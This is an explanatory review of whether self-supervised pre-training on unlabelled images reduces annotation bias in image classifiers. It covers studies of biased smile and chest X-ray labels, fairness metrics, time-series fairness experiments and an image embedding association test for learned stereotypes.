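# Does self-supervised pre-training without human labels reduce annotation bias in image classifiers?

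## Annotation bias and pre-training without labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as a breed of dog, a facial expression or a diagnosis. Nearly all are now neural networks, which learn from example pictures that each come with an answer, called a label. People assign the labels or write software that assigns them. Annotation bias is systematic error or prejudice in these labels. Both people and software can err more often for some groups than for others, and bias can also be built into the categories that annotators had to choose from.

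In self-supervised pre-training, a network first learns from images alone, on a task whose answers a computer can work out from the images, before it is trained on labelled examples. The main attraction is that unlabelled images are plentiful and labels cost money. Some researchers see a second advantage. Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021), in *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, point out that such networks train without "(potentially) biased human annotations". Others, including Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, think the method only looks free of bias.

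### Four places where bias can enter

A team building a classifier for facial expressions might draw up a list of expressions, collect photographs, and pay people to label each photograph with an expression from the list. Each step can introduce bias, and so can whatever the photographs happen to show.

Annotation bias includes both wrong labels and bad categories. Wrong labels are the most obvious kind, as when annotators label a smiling man "neutral" but a woman with the same smile "happy". Bad categories can do harm even when every annotator is careful, because annotators choose from a list someone else wrote, which may include insults or words that no photograph could justify.

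The way images are collected can also introduce bias, even when every label is correct. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes work by Kärkkäinen and Joo, who found that public face datasets lean strongly towards Caucasian faces and contain too few faces from other groups, including Latino people. A dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still be biased if it shows the women mostly in kitchens. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for finding such patterns, including the settings in which objects appear and the way a dataset portrays people. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) observe that X-rays from intensive care often show breathing tubes and chest drains, and that a network may link a diagnosis to the tube instead of the lung. This is a spurious correlation, a link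 between the label and an irrelevant feature that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe the medical case with a causal diagram. A patient has a condition, the condition shows up in a scan, and someone records a diagnosis. A patient's group can affect how common the condition is, how it looks in the scan, or how people record it. Annotation bias arises at the recording step, when patients with the same condition get different labels. In their hypothetical example, a program that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports handles English better than Spanish, so patients in some places get worse labels. They also accept that a group difference in labelling can be legitimate, as when doctors consider a patient's age before diagnosing osteoporosis.

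Different causes can produce the same pattern in a dataset. If a dataset has more women than men labeled happy, the women may have been happier, the photographers may have preferred smiling women, or the annotators may have judged men's and women's expressions differently. To show annotation bias, a researcher therefore needs a standard that does not depend on the original labels.

### Documented cases

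The creators of ImageNet, the dataset behind much of modern image recognition, took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. They queried search engines for each noun and paid online workers to click on the pictures that matched. The full dataset holds about 14.2 million images under 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 describe people. For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked twelve graduate students to review the people categories. The students flagged 1,593 as unsafe, meaning either offensive, such as slurs, or liable to offend when misapplied, such as labels for sexual orientation. Those categories covered 600,040 images. Yang and colleagues judged only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories to be visual. "Philanthropist", for example, is not something a worker can see in a photograph, so workers asked to pick out philanthropists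 have to choose people who look to them like philanthropists.

Twelve students from one department are a small panel, and Yang and colleagues say that offensiveness is subjective and shifts over time. The case also has limited reach, because most research uses a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A network trained on the subset never had a slur as a target label. However, most of the subset's pictures come from Europe and the United States.

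For wrong labels, the best-documented case concerns smiles. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, needed a measure of expression that did not rest on anyone's impression of a mood, and they found it in facial muscles. A standard coding scheme defines happiness as raised cheeks together with lip corners pulled up. Chen and Joo used a program, OpenFace, to detect both movements, and then asked whether women and men with the same movements got the same label. In symbols, labels are unbiased if

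$$P(Y=1 \mid AU, Z=\text{man}) = P(Y=1 \mid AU, Z=\text{woman}),$$

where $Y=1$ means that the annotators chose "happy", $AU$ stands for the muscle movements and $Z$ for gender. Holding the muscles fixed is what separates biased labelling from a collection that simply contains more smiling women.

In the hand-labelled part of AffectNet, a large set of faces from the web, annotators labelled women happy more often than men with the same facial movements. Among faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, they called 72.5% of the women and 60.8% of the men happy. When both movements were present, the figures were 86.0% and 77.8%. Two other web collections showed gaps in the same direction. For anger, men were more likely to get the label. Chen and Joo found no systematic difference between racial groups, though their datasets contained mostly white faces.

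To check whether women in the "raised lip corners" group were labeled "happy" more often because they smiled harder, Chen and Joo used the intensity of each movement instead of a yes or no. Gender still predicted the label. They also tested OpenFace on 24,600 expert-coded images and found nearly identical accuracy for women and men. Their contrast with laboratory photographs is weaker. They report no significant gap in two small laboratory sets, yet in one of them, the Chicago Face Database, 48.7% of women and 38.3% of men with raised lip corners alone were labeled "happy". That gap is almost as wide as AffectNet's, and it may not have reached significance because the set has only 1,207 photographs.

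The bias carries over into a trained classifier. Chen and Joo trained one on the raw labels of a web collection and tested it on laboratory faces, where the same share of women and men were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. They then swapped training labels at random until women and men with the same muscle movements were labelled "happy" at equal rates. After retraining, the figures were 36.6% for women and 36.0% for men. The second training set was also balanced by gender and muscle movement, so the relabelling may not account for all of the improvement.

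Chest X-rays are the medical example, and software does most of their labelling. The large public collections contain hundreds of thousands of images, too many for radiologists to label afresh, so their makers used programs to extract labels from the written reports. One common program, the CheXpert labeller, uses hand-written rules to look for 14 findings. It can misread a simple negative. Rafferty and colleagues show a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia", which the program marked as pneumonia.

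The program also makes the opposite error and misses disease. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the program had marked "No Finding". The label was correct for only 64.1% of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Zhang and colleagues add that older patients tend to have several illnesses, which makes their reports harder for anyone to label. The radiologist read only the text, so the check could not catch mistakes in the reports themselves.

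A later comparison also found that labelling errors varied with patients' age. For *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024), three radiologists checked four labelling programs on two collections. The CheXpert labeller got more than 90% of entries right in both, but this score is not directly comparable with the earlier 64.1% because it covers all 14 findings on every report, including the many that are absent. Three of the programs, including CheXpert, had their highest error rates in patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. The language model GPT-4 had its highest in patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* still uses the CheXpert labeller for a collection of 230,697 radiographs.

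### The two training stages

A typical classifier has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a much smaller part that turns the features into a category. Training the encoder takes many images, so developers usually train it once on a large general collection (pre-training) and then adapt it to a specific task with a smaller labelled set (fine-tuning).

In supervised pre-training, the encoder learns to predict human labels, usually the ImageNet categories, while in self-supervised pre-training it learns from the same kind of images without labels. Fine-tuning uses labels in either case and may update all or part of the network. To find out what the encoder has learned, researchers often freeze it and train a single-layer classifier, called a linear probe, on its features. Training the probe also requires labels.

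Ramapuram and colleagues pre-trained an encoder without labels on 162,770 images from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They then added a single layer on top and used the labels of those same images to teach the network 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing necktie". They tried five versions of this second stage, from freezing the whole encoder to training all of it.

The chest X-ray classifiers of Zhang and colleagues show why it matters to distinguish pre-training from later training. Their encoder was trained first on the ImageNet categories and then on the output of the CheXpert labeller. Self-supervised pre-training would have removed the ImageNet labels, but not the CheXpert labels and their errors in the oldest patients.

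### Where a human label enters the calculation

Training a network means adjusting it to lower a number, the loss, that measures how wrong it currently is. For supervised training the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. Suppose the network gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 for a photo of a smiling man. If the annotator labeled the photo "happy", the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If the annotator labeled it "not happy", the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30, and training will make the network less likely to classify such faces as happy. When annotators make this mistake mainly with men, the network can lower its loss by using image features that distinguish men from women.

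Contrastive learning, the best-known family of self-supervised methods, does without $y_i$. The method SimCLR, from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The network turns every copy into a list of numbers $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of one image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

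where sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, $k$ runs over all the other copies in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant that the developer sets. The loss falls when copies of one image move together and copies of different images move apart. Take a batch of two photographs, hence four copies. If a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each copy of the other photograph, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.34. It stays at 0.34 whatever an annotator wrote about either picture.

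The two formulas have much the same form because each takes the logarithm of the share that the network gives to the right answer. In the contrastive loss, the right answer for copy $i$ is "copy $j$". *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a loss of nearly the contrastive form from a supervised objective. So contrastive training has a target, which the computer supplies, but people still decide which images to include and which alterations the network should learn to ignore.

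Clustering methods sort images into groups by their features and train the network to predict each image's group. Masked-image methods hide parts of an image and train the network to fill them in.

### Measuring a gap between groups

The counts below are invented. A classifier looks for a disease in 200 women and 200 men, half of whom have it. The last row shows the same predictions for the women scored against faulty labels, which record 20 of the sick women as healthy.

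| Group and labels | Sick, detected | Sick, missed | Healthy, false alarm | Healthy, cleared | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, correct labels | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Men, correct labels | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Women, faulty labels | 70 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 90% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Subgroup disparity is the difference in performance between groups. With correct labels it comes to 10 percentage points of accuracy. Worst-group performance is the score of the group on which the classifier does worst, here the women's 80%. Equalized odds is a stricter test, which compares error rates separately for the sick and the healthy. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, write it as

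$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\},$$

with $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the label and $A$ for the group. Both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match. In the example the false positive rates do, at 10%, but the classifier detects 70% of sick women and 90% of sick men, so it fails.

The gap does not measure how well the classifier performs for any group. If the classifier began to miss 30 sick men instead of 10, it would satisfy equalized odds without helping any women. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods for pushing chest X-ray classifiers towards equalized odds and found that the methods closed the gaps by making performance worse for every group. This is a good reason to report worst-group performance next to the gap, as Ramapuram and colleagues do.

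### Gaps without annotation bias, and annotation bias without gaps

Performance disparities between subgroups often have causes other than bad labels. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) split a classifier's expected error in a group into three parts: how far its average prediction lies from the best possible one, how much its predictions vary with the training sample, and the error that even the best possible classifier would make. Faulty training labels can raise the first two parts but not the third, which may still differ between groups, for instance because breast tissue obscures part of the chest in an X-ray. Petersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues in which classifiers trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, such as a collapsed lung.

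In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove for several simple settings that even the best possible predictor, given correct and representative data, will usually perform differently across groups. One reason is that one group may contain more borderline cases.

Chest X-rays offer a real example, with reservations. According to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, classifiers wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Zhang and colleagues found that label errors did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, and that labels were worst among the very old. Because these patterns differ, errors in extracting labels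 from reports seem a poor explanation for most of the gaps in underdiagnosis. But their check had only about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and could have missed a small difference. The radiologists' reports may also have been biased already.

The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which the labels are biased but the scores show no gap. The classifier misses as many sick women as before, but its accuracy for women, measured against the faulty labels, rises from 80% to 90% and matches its accuracy for men. Petersen and colleagues note that nobody can detect systematic label errors from a test set that shares them. If the errors are random instead, the classifier may still learn the right rule, and then its true performance is better than its score.

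Biased labels can leave a classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) describe an experiment in which they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the altered labels, and tested them on the original ones. They did this for eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a patient characteristic, such as sex or age. The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a network could tell from the images which group a patient belonged to. They measured this as an AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Where the AUC was below 0.9, as for sex in photographs of the retina, they found no significant loss of accuracy. The network could not treat the groups differently, so the correct labels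 in one group compensated for the wrong labels in the other. In chest X-rays, where networks could recognise a patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.98, they could learn a separate rule for each group, and the mislabelled group tended to lose the most accuracy.

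## The case that removing labels removes their bias

If biased labels can teach a network a separate rule for each group, one remedy is to train most of the network without labels, using self-supervised pre-training. The argument is that the encoder's features then cannot absorb the labels' bias, whereas features learned from labels can. Fine-tuning does use labels, but it starts from existing features and has limited power to change them, so the resulting classifier should have less annotation bias than one trained on labels from the start.

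### How the argument developed

The argument began as a brief remark about biased annotations in the second sentence of Ramapuram and colleagues' introduction. They gave no source for it and went on to study a different question. Their experiment compared ways of fine-tuning, and every model learned from the same labels, so it could not show whether less biased labels would have made a difference.

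The remark reappears in a 2024 workshop paper by Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, *Evaluating Fairness in Self-supervised and Supervised Models for Sequential Data*. They wrote that self-supervised models "may avoid such pitfalls" because they pre-train without human annotations. The pitfalls included a skin-lesion classifier that had about half its original accuracy on Black patients, and oximeters, sensors that estimate blood oxygen and often give wrong readings for people of colour. But they attributed the oximeter errors to validation in mostly white populations, which removing labels would not fix.

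Later that year the same team published a larger study, *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (2024). The sentence now began "Preliminary evidence suggests", but still cited only Ramapuram and colleagues. Yfantidou and colleagues also explain the reasoning and test it. They argue that supervised training can amplify the bias in labels as it forms features, and that fine-tuning has less capacity to bias features that already exist. They add that contrastive learning rewards features that stay the same when an example is altered, which is similar to the aim of methods for removing bias. They also warn that calling the approach inherently fair would be too simple, since the data may carry bias and fine-tuning may amplify it.

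Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) make a medical version of this argument in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a review of foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained once and adapted to many tasks. They write that self-supervised learning minimises "labeling bias", and that this is especially valuable in medicine because a patient's characteristics may influence how clinicians annotate. This concern is reasonable, but they support it by citing a survey of what patients in northern Ethiopia want from a hospital. They base the claim that self-supervised models are fairer on *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* by Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), who changed the training images as well as removing the labels.

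In the journal version, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2026) keep the claim but add that training on images paired with text brings label bias back. They also point out that foundation models need fewer labels for fine-tuning. In one result they cite, such models matched supervised ones on unfamiliar data with 1% to 33% of the labels. A hospital that needs a tenth as many labels could afford to have radiologists assign them, instead of relying on error-prone software to extract them from reports.

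### What is true by construction and what needs evidence

The smile and chest X-ray studies provide evidence that labels are biased in particular datasets. Self-supervised pre-training ignores labels by construction, since its loss has no term for them. Critics such as Sirotkin and colleagues agree that label choice cannot explain the biases of a model that never used labels, and they look for the explanation in the images.

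In practice, labels can still affect which encoder a developer keeps. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an encoder trained without labels on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. During training, a linear probe repeatedly measured how accurately the features predicted the label "Attractive" and how far the predictions were from equalized odds between men and women. After 49 passes through the data, accuracy was 72.0% and the equalized-odds gap was 3.2%. After 200 passes, accuracy had risen to 75.8% and the gap to 31.7%. A developer who used the labels to pick the most accurate encoder would have chosen a much less fair one.

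The features contain no annotation bias by construction, but the same result shows that this does not guarantee that they are less biased than supervised features, or that a classifier built on them will be fair. The probe's labels were the same throughout, so the widening gap came from changes in what the encoder had learned from the images. The result covers one method on one dataset, and the "Attractive" labels reflect the annotators' taste, but it is enough to show that the fairness of label-free features has to be measured.

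The argument also requires supervised features to absorb label bias, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used a collection of about 192,000 mammograms to train networks to distinguish dense from less dense breast tissue. They grouped patients by make of scanner, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they deliberately mislabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as less dense.

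When the errors affected only Fujifilm scanners, which supplied 2.7% of the images, the features of dense Fujifilm images moved towards those of less dense tissue. The network detected 75.0% of dense Fujifilm images, down from 92.3%. The features of images from Hologic scanners, which supplied 89% of the collection, barely moved. Stanley and colleagues then put the same kind of errors into a random third of the collection, which no network could recognise as a group. The features of dense images shifted in all three thirds, and detection hardly changed. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a related effect in networks that trace the outlines of objects, where the groups' features moved further apart as the labels for one group became more systematically wrong.

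A self-supervised encoder could not have shifted in response to the mammogram labels during pre-training. But Stanley and colleagues trained on the labels of the task itself. If a self-supervised method replaced only ImageNet pre-training, the errors in those labels would still be present during fine-tuning, as would the CheXpert errors. The argument is therefore strongest when the alternative is to train the whole network on the biased task labels.

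Stanley and colleagues also found that labelling errors do harm when they affect the choice of cut-off, the score above which a classifier counts tissue as dense. Developers need labels to set a cut-off however they pre-train, so changing the encoder would not prevent this harm. When the errors affected Hologic images, the network detected 89.8% of dense Hologic cases with a cut-off set on correctly labelled images, but 51.8% with a cut-off set on images that had the same labelling errors.

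The remaining claim is that fine-tuning can change existing features only slightly. This is true by construction if the whole encoder is frozen, but otherwise it needs evidence, and some of the evidence is against it. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) assembled sets of images such as surfboards alone, surfboards with men and surfboards with women. They measured how similar a network's features were within and between sets, fine-tuned the network, and checked whether the ranking of similarities stayed the same. Supervised networks pre-trained on very large collections, such as the full ImageNet, were more likely to keep their original associations than self-supervised networks were.

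Fine-tuning may change self-supervised features more than supervised ones. This could help correct a bad encoder, but it would also give biased labels more influence. However, the two self-supervised networks learned from the 1,000-category subset of ImageNet, while the supervised features came from the larger collection, which may explain why they were more stable.

### A test on three health datasets

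Yfantidou and colleagues tested the argument by comparing self-supervised models with models trained from scratch on labels. All three of their datasets are time series, which record measurements repeatedly over time, rather than images, so the results apply to image classifiers only by analogy. The team ruled out CelebA, an image dataset, because it wanted data that combined several kinds of measurement.

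MIMIC contains intensive-care records, and the task was to use 48 hours of measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. MESA contains movement and light readings from about 1,800 people, and the task was to tell whether they were asleep. GLOBEM contains data on the phone use, sleep and location of several hundred people, and the task was to detect depression.

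The self-supervised method was a version of SimCLR that made altered copies of a signal by rescaling it or turning it upside down. Its encoder had only three layers. For fine-tuning, the team used gradual unfreezing. They first froze all three layers and trained only the classifier on top, then also trained the last layer, then the last two, then all three. Each step gives the labels more influence over the features. They also tried freezing other combinations of layers, and trained more than 100 models in all. The best self-supervised version kept the middle layer frozen and trained the first and last.

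To measure fairness, Yfantidou and colleagues took the ratio of a rate in a disadvantaged group to the same rate in an advantaged group, and calculated how far it lay from 1:

$$\text{deviation from parity} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{rate in disadvantaged group}}{\text{rate in advantaged group}}\right|$$

If a model predicts death for 12% of one group and 10% of the other, the ratio is 1.2, which deviates from 1 by 0.2. The team counts a deviation of up to 0.2 as fair. They calculated this deviation for the rate of positive predictions and for four kinds of error, then averaged the results. The table compares the supervised model with the best self-supervised version.

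| Dataset | Task | AUC, supervised | AUC, self-supervised | Average deviation, supervised | Average deviation, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Death in hospital | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| MESA | Asleep or awake | 0.83 | 0.81 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| GLOBEM | Depression | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

On MIMIC and GLOBEM, the self-supervised model came closer to parity but performed slightly worse. Yfantidou and colleagues reported improvements in parity of 13% and 30%. They suggest that no difference appeared on MESA because the task was too simple or the groups were too evenly balanced. The workshop paper, which covered only MIMIC, had found a similar improvement using a single measure, the ratio of overall error rates, whose deviation fell from 0.125 to 0.095.

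The MIMIC improvement is fragile. The larger study lists 25 ratios for that dataset, five for each of five patient characteristics, and a plain average of their deviations from parity fell only from 0.26 to 0.25. False positive rates came closer to parity for age, gender and insurance, but false negative rates, the share of deaths the model failed to predict, moved further from parity for age, ethnicity, insurance and language. For insurance, the disadvantaged group's false negative rate was 1.17 times the other group's under the supervised model and 1.31 times under the self-supervised one.

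AUC for Black patients fell slightly, from 0.762 under the supervised model to 0.759 under the self-supervised one. The gap between their AUC and the figure for all patients still narrowed, from 0.077 to 0.070, because the overall figure fell further. The pattern is clearer across insurance groups. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUC stayed at 0.79 for patients on Medicaid and dropped from 0.98 to 0.94 for those who paid for their own care.

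GLOBEM shows the largest improvement, but it is also the least convincing, because the confidence intervals of both models include 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. A model that guesses can look fair because it performs about equally badly for every group. White participants, for example, lost their advantage when their AUC fell from 0.651 under the supervised model to 0.524 under the self-supervised one. For participants with disabilities, the AUC fell from 0.613 to 0.323, though they made up only about 7% of the sample and both estimates are very uncertain.

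### Did the labels make the difference?

Even if the improvements are real, it is not clear that they came from avoiding biased labels. In MIMIC the label is whether the patient died, which leaves little room for prejudice in recording it. Doctors' decisions may have affected who died, but that is a different problem from an annotator misjudging a case. GLOBEM's labels come from people's own reports of depression, which may well be more reliable for some groups than others, but the team had no independent standard to check them against.

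Gradual unfreezing indirectly tests whether labels are the main source of unfairness. Yfantidou and colleagues found a U-shaped pattern on MIMIC and GLOBEM, with the lowest deviation when they froze part of the encoder. They read this as a balance between what the network learns from raw data and what it learns from labels. If labels were the main source of unfairness, the model with a fully frozen encoder should have been the fairest, since labels shaped the least of it.

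The detailed MIMIC figures vary more by attribute than the U-shaped pattern suggests. The frozen encoder came closest to parity for age, ethnicity and insurance, which is consistent with the argument. It did much worse on gender, where one group's false positive rate was 2.19 times the other's, compared with 1.34 for the supervised model and 1.18 for the partly frozen one. Evidently, a classifier built on features learned without labels could still perform very unevenly across groups.

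In another experiment, Yfantidou and colleagues limited the labelled MIMIC data to between 10 and 150 examples from each ethnic group. With 20 or fewer per group, the two approaches were about equally far from parity, but from 40 upwards the self-supervised model improved faster. If this carried over to images, a team with a small budget for careful labelling would have a good reason to pre-train without labels, whether or not its labels were biased.

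Yfantidou and colleagues also found that the supervised and self-supervised models' features differed most for the groups on which the models performed worst, such as Black patients and those on Medicaid. They suggest that the self-supervised model may have learned patterns in these patients' data that the supervised model missed because it relied more on labels. That may be true, but AUC did not improve for either group.

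The self-supervised model relied less on labels, but its features still differed between patient groups. Yfantidou and colleagues picked the most typical patient in each group and measured how far apart these patients lay in feature space. The average distance was 4.32 in the supervised model and 7.34 in the self-supervised one, though these figures are not strictly comparable because two networks can use different scales. Within the self-supervised model, however, Medicaid patients also lay closer to one another than to patients who paid for themselves, a pattern the supervised model did not show. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* points out that such separation is not unfair in itself. It could still matter during fine-tuning, because in Jones and Glocker's experiment biased labels did the most damage where networks could easily distinguish the groups.

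## The case that images carry bias without labels

Self-supervised pre-training removes the labels, but critics such as Sirotkin and colleagues argue that images alone can teach a network stereotypes, because photographs show social groups in different settings. A classifier built on that network could then treat groups differently even if every annotator had worked perfectly, though this would not be annotation bias.

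### How a network learns what goes together

Suppose a collection contains many photographs of men at desks and few of women at desks. In contrastive learning, one crop of a photograph may contain a man's face and another the desk. Training then brings the features of men's faces closer to those of desks, and does so less often for women's faces. The network ends up linking men with desks, although no one labeled the photographs.

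Networks that learn by filling in images can pick up the same kind of link. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested iGPT, which learns to predict each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. They cropped computer-generated portraits of five women and five men below the neck and had iGPT complete each portrait eight times. For women, 52.5% of the completions showed a bikini or a low-cut top. For men, 42.5% showed a suit or other work clothes, and 7.5% showed a bare chest or a low-cut top. Ten faces are too few for reliable percentages, but iGPT trained without labels, so it must have learned from images what to draw under a face.

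Photographs on the web show women and men in different places. Wang and colleagues, who built the REVISE tool, analyzed OpenImages, a large collection of Flickr photos. Steed and Caliskan cite their finding that a larger share of the pictures of women were set in a home or hotel, while men appeared more often in industrial and construction scenes. But most of the networks that researchers have tested for stereotypes were trained on ImageNet, and Steed and Caliskan assume, without measuring it, that ImageNet portrays people in much the same way.

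### Human choices inside "unlabelled" ImageNet

Developers who use ImageNet without labels discard the category names but keep pictures that were chosen to fit those categories. A photograph was unlikely to enter the collection as a picture of a bridegroom unless it looked like one to ImageNet's paid workers. If search engines and workers both favour white bridegrooms, the training data will contain few others, even when the labels are removed.

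Even in the usual 1,000-category subset of ImageNet, people appear in many pictures of other things. In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) used software to caption the subset's 1.28 million images and redraw men as women and women as men. This produced 159,393 altered images, about one for every eight originals.

Some of the annotators' bias can remain in a dataset after their labels are removed, because their judgements also determined which images to include. But a stereotype in an ImageNet-trained network does not prove that training on a less curated collection would have produced the same one. Developers could also pre-train on images without people, but that changes the images as well as removing the labels.

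### The Image Embedding Association Test

Steed and Caliskan looked for stereotypes in image features by adapting the Implicit Association Test, a psychology test that measures how quickly people pair concepts. Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things pairs the two faster than they pair insects with pleasant things. Other researchers had already adapted the test to language models, replacing reaction times with similarities between the lists of numbers that the models use for words. Steed and Caliskan did the same for images and called their version the Image Embedding Association Test, "embedding" being another word for an image's features.

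The test needs four sets of images. To find out whether a network links men with careers and women with family, a researcher collects pictures of men ($X$), women ($Y$), careers ($A$) and family ($B$), and runs them all through the encoder. Each picture $w$ of a man or woman then gets a score:

$$s(w,A,B) = \underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{mean}} \cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\mathrm{mean}} \cos(w,b)$$

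Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture with an average similarity of 0.32 to the career images and 0.20 to the family images scores 0.12. The effect size compares the scores of the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\underset{x \in X}{\mathrm{mean}}\, s(x,A,B) - \underset{y \in Y}{\mathrm{mean}}\, s(y,A,B)}{\underset{w \in X \cup Y}{\mathrm{std}}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

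The denominator is the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how widely they vary. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With two groups of equal size, $d$ cannot exceed 2.

If two pictures of men score 0.12 and 0.08, and two of women score 0 and −0.04, the group means are 0.10 and −0.02, which differ by 0.12. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.073, so the effect size is 0.12 / 0.073, or about 1.64, which is very large by the usual convention. It would be just as large if every score were a hundred times smaller, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. A large effect size therefore means that the groups' scores overlap little, which can happen even when the similarities hardly differ.

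A permutation test then checks how easily chance could produce such a difference. It divides the pictures into two groups in every possible way, regardless of who is in them. The p-value is the proportion of these divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four pictures can be divided into a first and a second pair in only six ways, and in the example only the original division gives a difference as large as 0.12. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17. No set of scores could make it smaller, because the original division always counts as one of the six.

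| Pictures per group | Possible divisions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With fewer than five pictures per group, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however strong the association.

### Two networks and fifteen human biases

Steed and Caliskan applied the test to iGPT and SimCLRv2 (a later version of the contrastive method SimCLR), both trained on ImageNet without labels. They tried to reproduce 15 associations that psychologists had studied in people, using the psychologists' own pictures where these existed. For most of the others, they ran image searches for words such as "father" and "office", and preferred pictures with plain backgrounds so that the setting would not influence the results.

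They counted an association as present if its p-value was below 0.1, a lenient threshold. By that standard, 8 of the 15 associations appeared in at least one network. The table gives 10 of the 15 tests. A positive effect size means the association runs in the direction stated.

| Association | Pictures per group | Effect size, iGPT | Effect size, SimCLRv2 | p below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69 | Both |
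| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62 | 0.74 | Both |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 | −0.10 | iGPT |
| Arab-Muslims unpleasant, others pleasant | 10 | 0.86 | 1.06 | Both |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38 | Both |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 | −0.19 | iGPT |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 | −0.30 | iGPT |
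| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 | Neither |
| Non-disabled people pleasant, disabled people unpleasant | 4 | 0.02 | −0.38 | Neither |
| Straight people pleasant, gay people unpleasant | 9 | 0.03 | −0.04 | Neither |

The total of eight includes the harmless preference for flowers and counts the weapon association twice, once with old-fashioned weapons and once with modern ones. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the results as a whole. Fifteen tests on two networks give 30 results, of which about three should have p-values below 0.1 by chance, and 13 did. Steed and Caliskan also ran the test on 1,000 random groupings of the flower and insect pictures, and 10.3% had p-values below 0.1, close to the expected 10%.

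The gender–career result is the most convincing of the social associations because it is based on 40 pictures of each gender and has a p-value below 0.01 in both networks.

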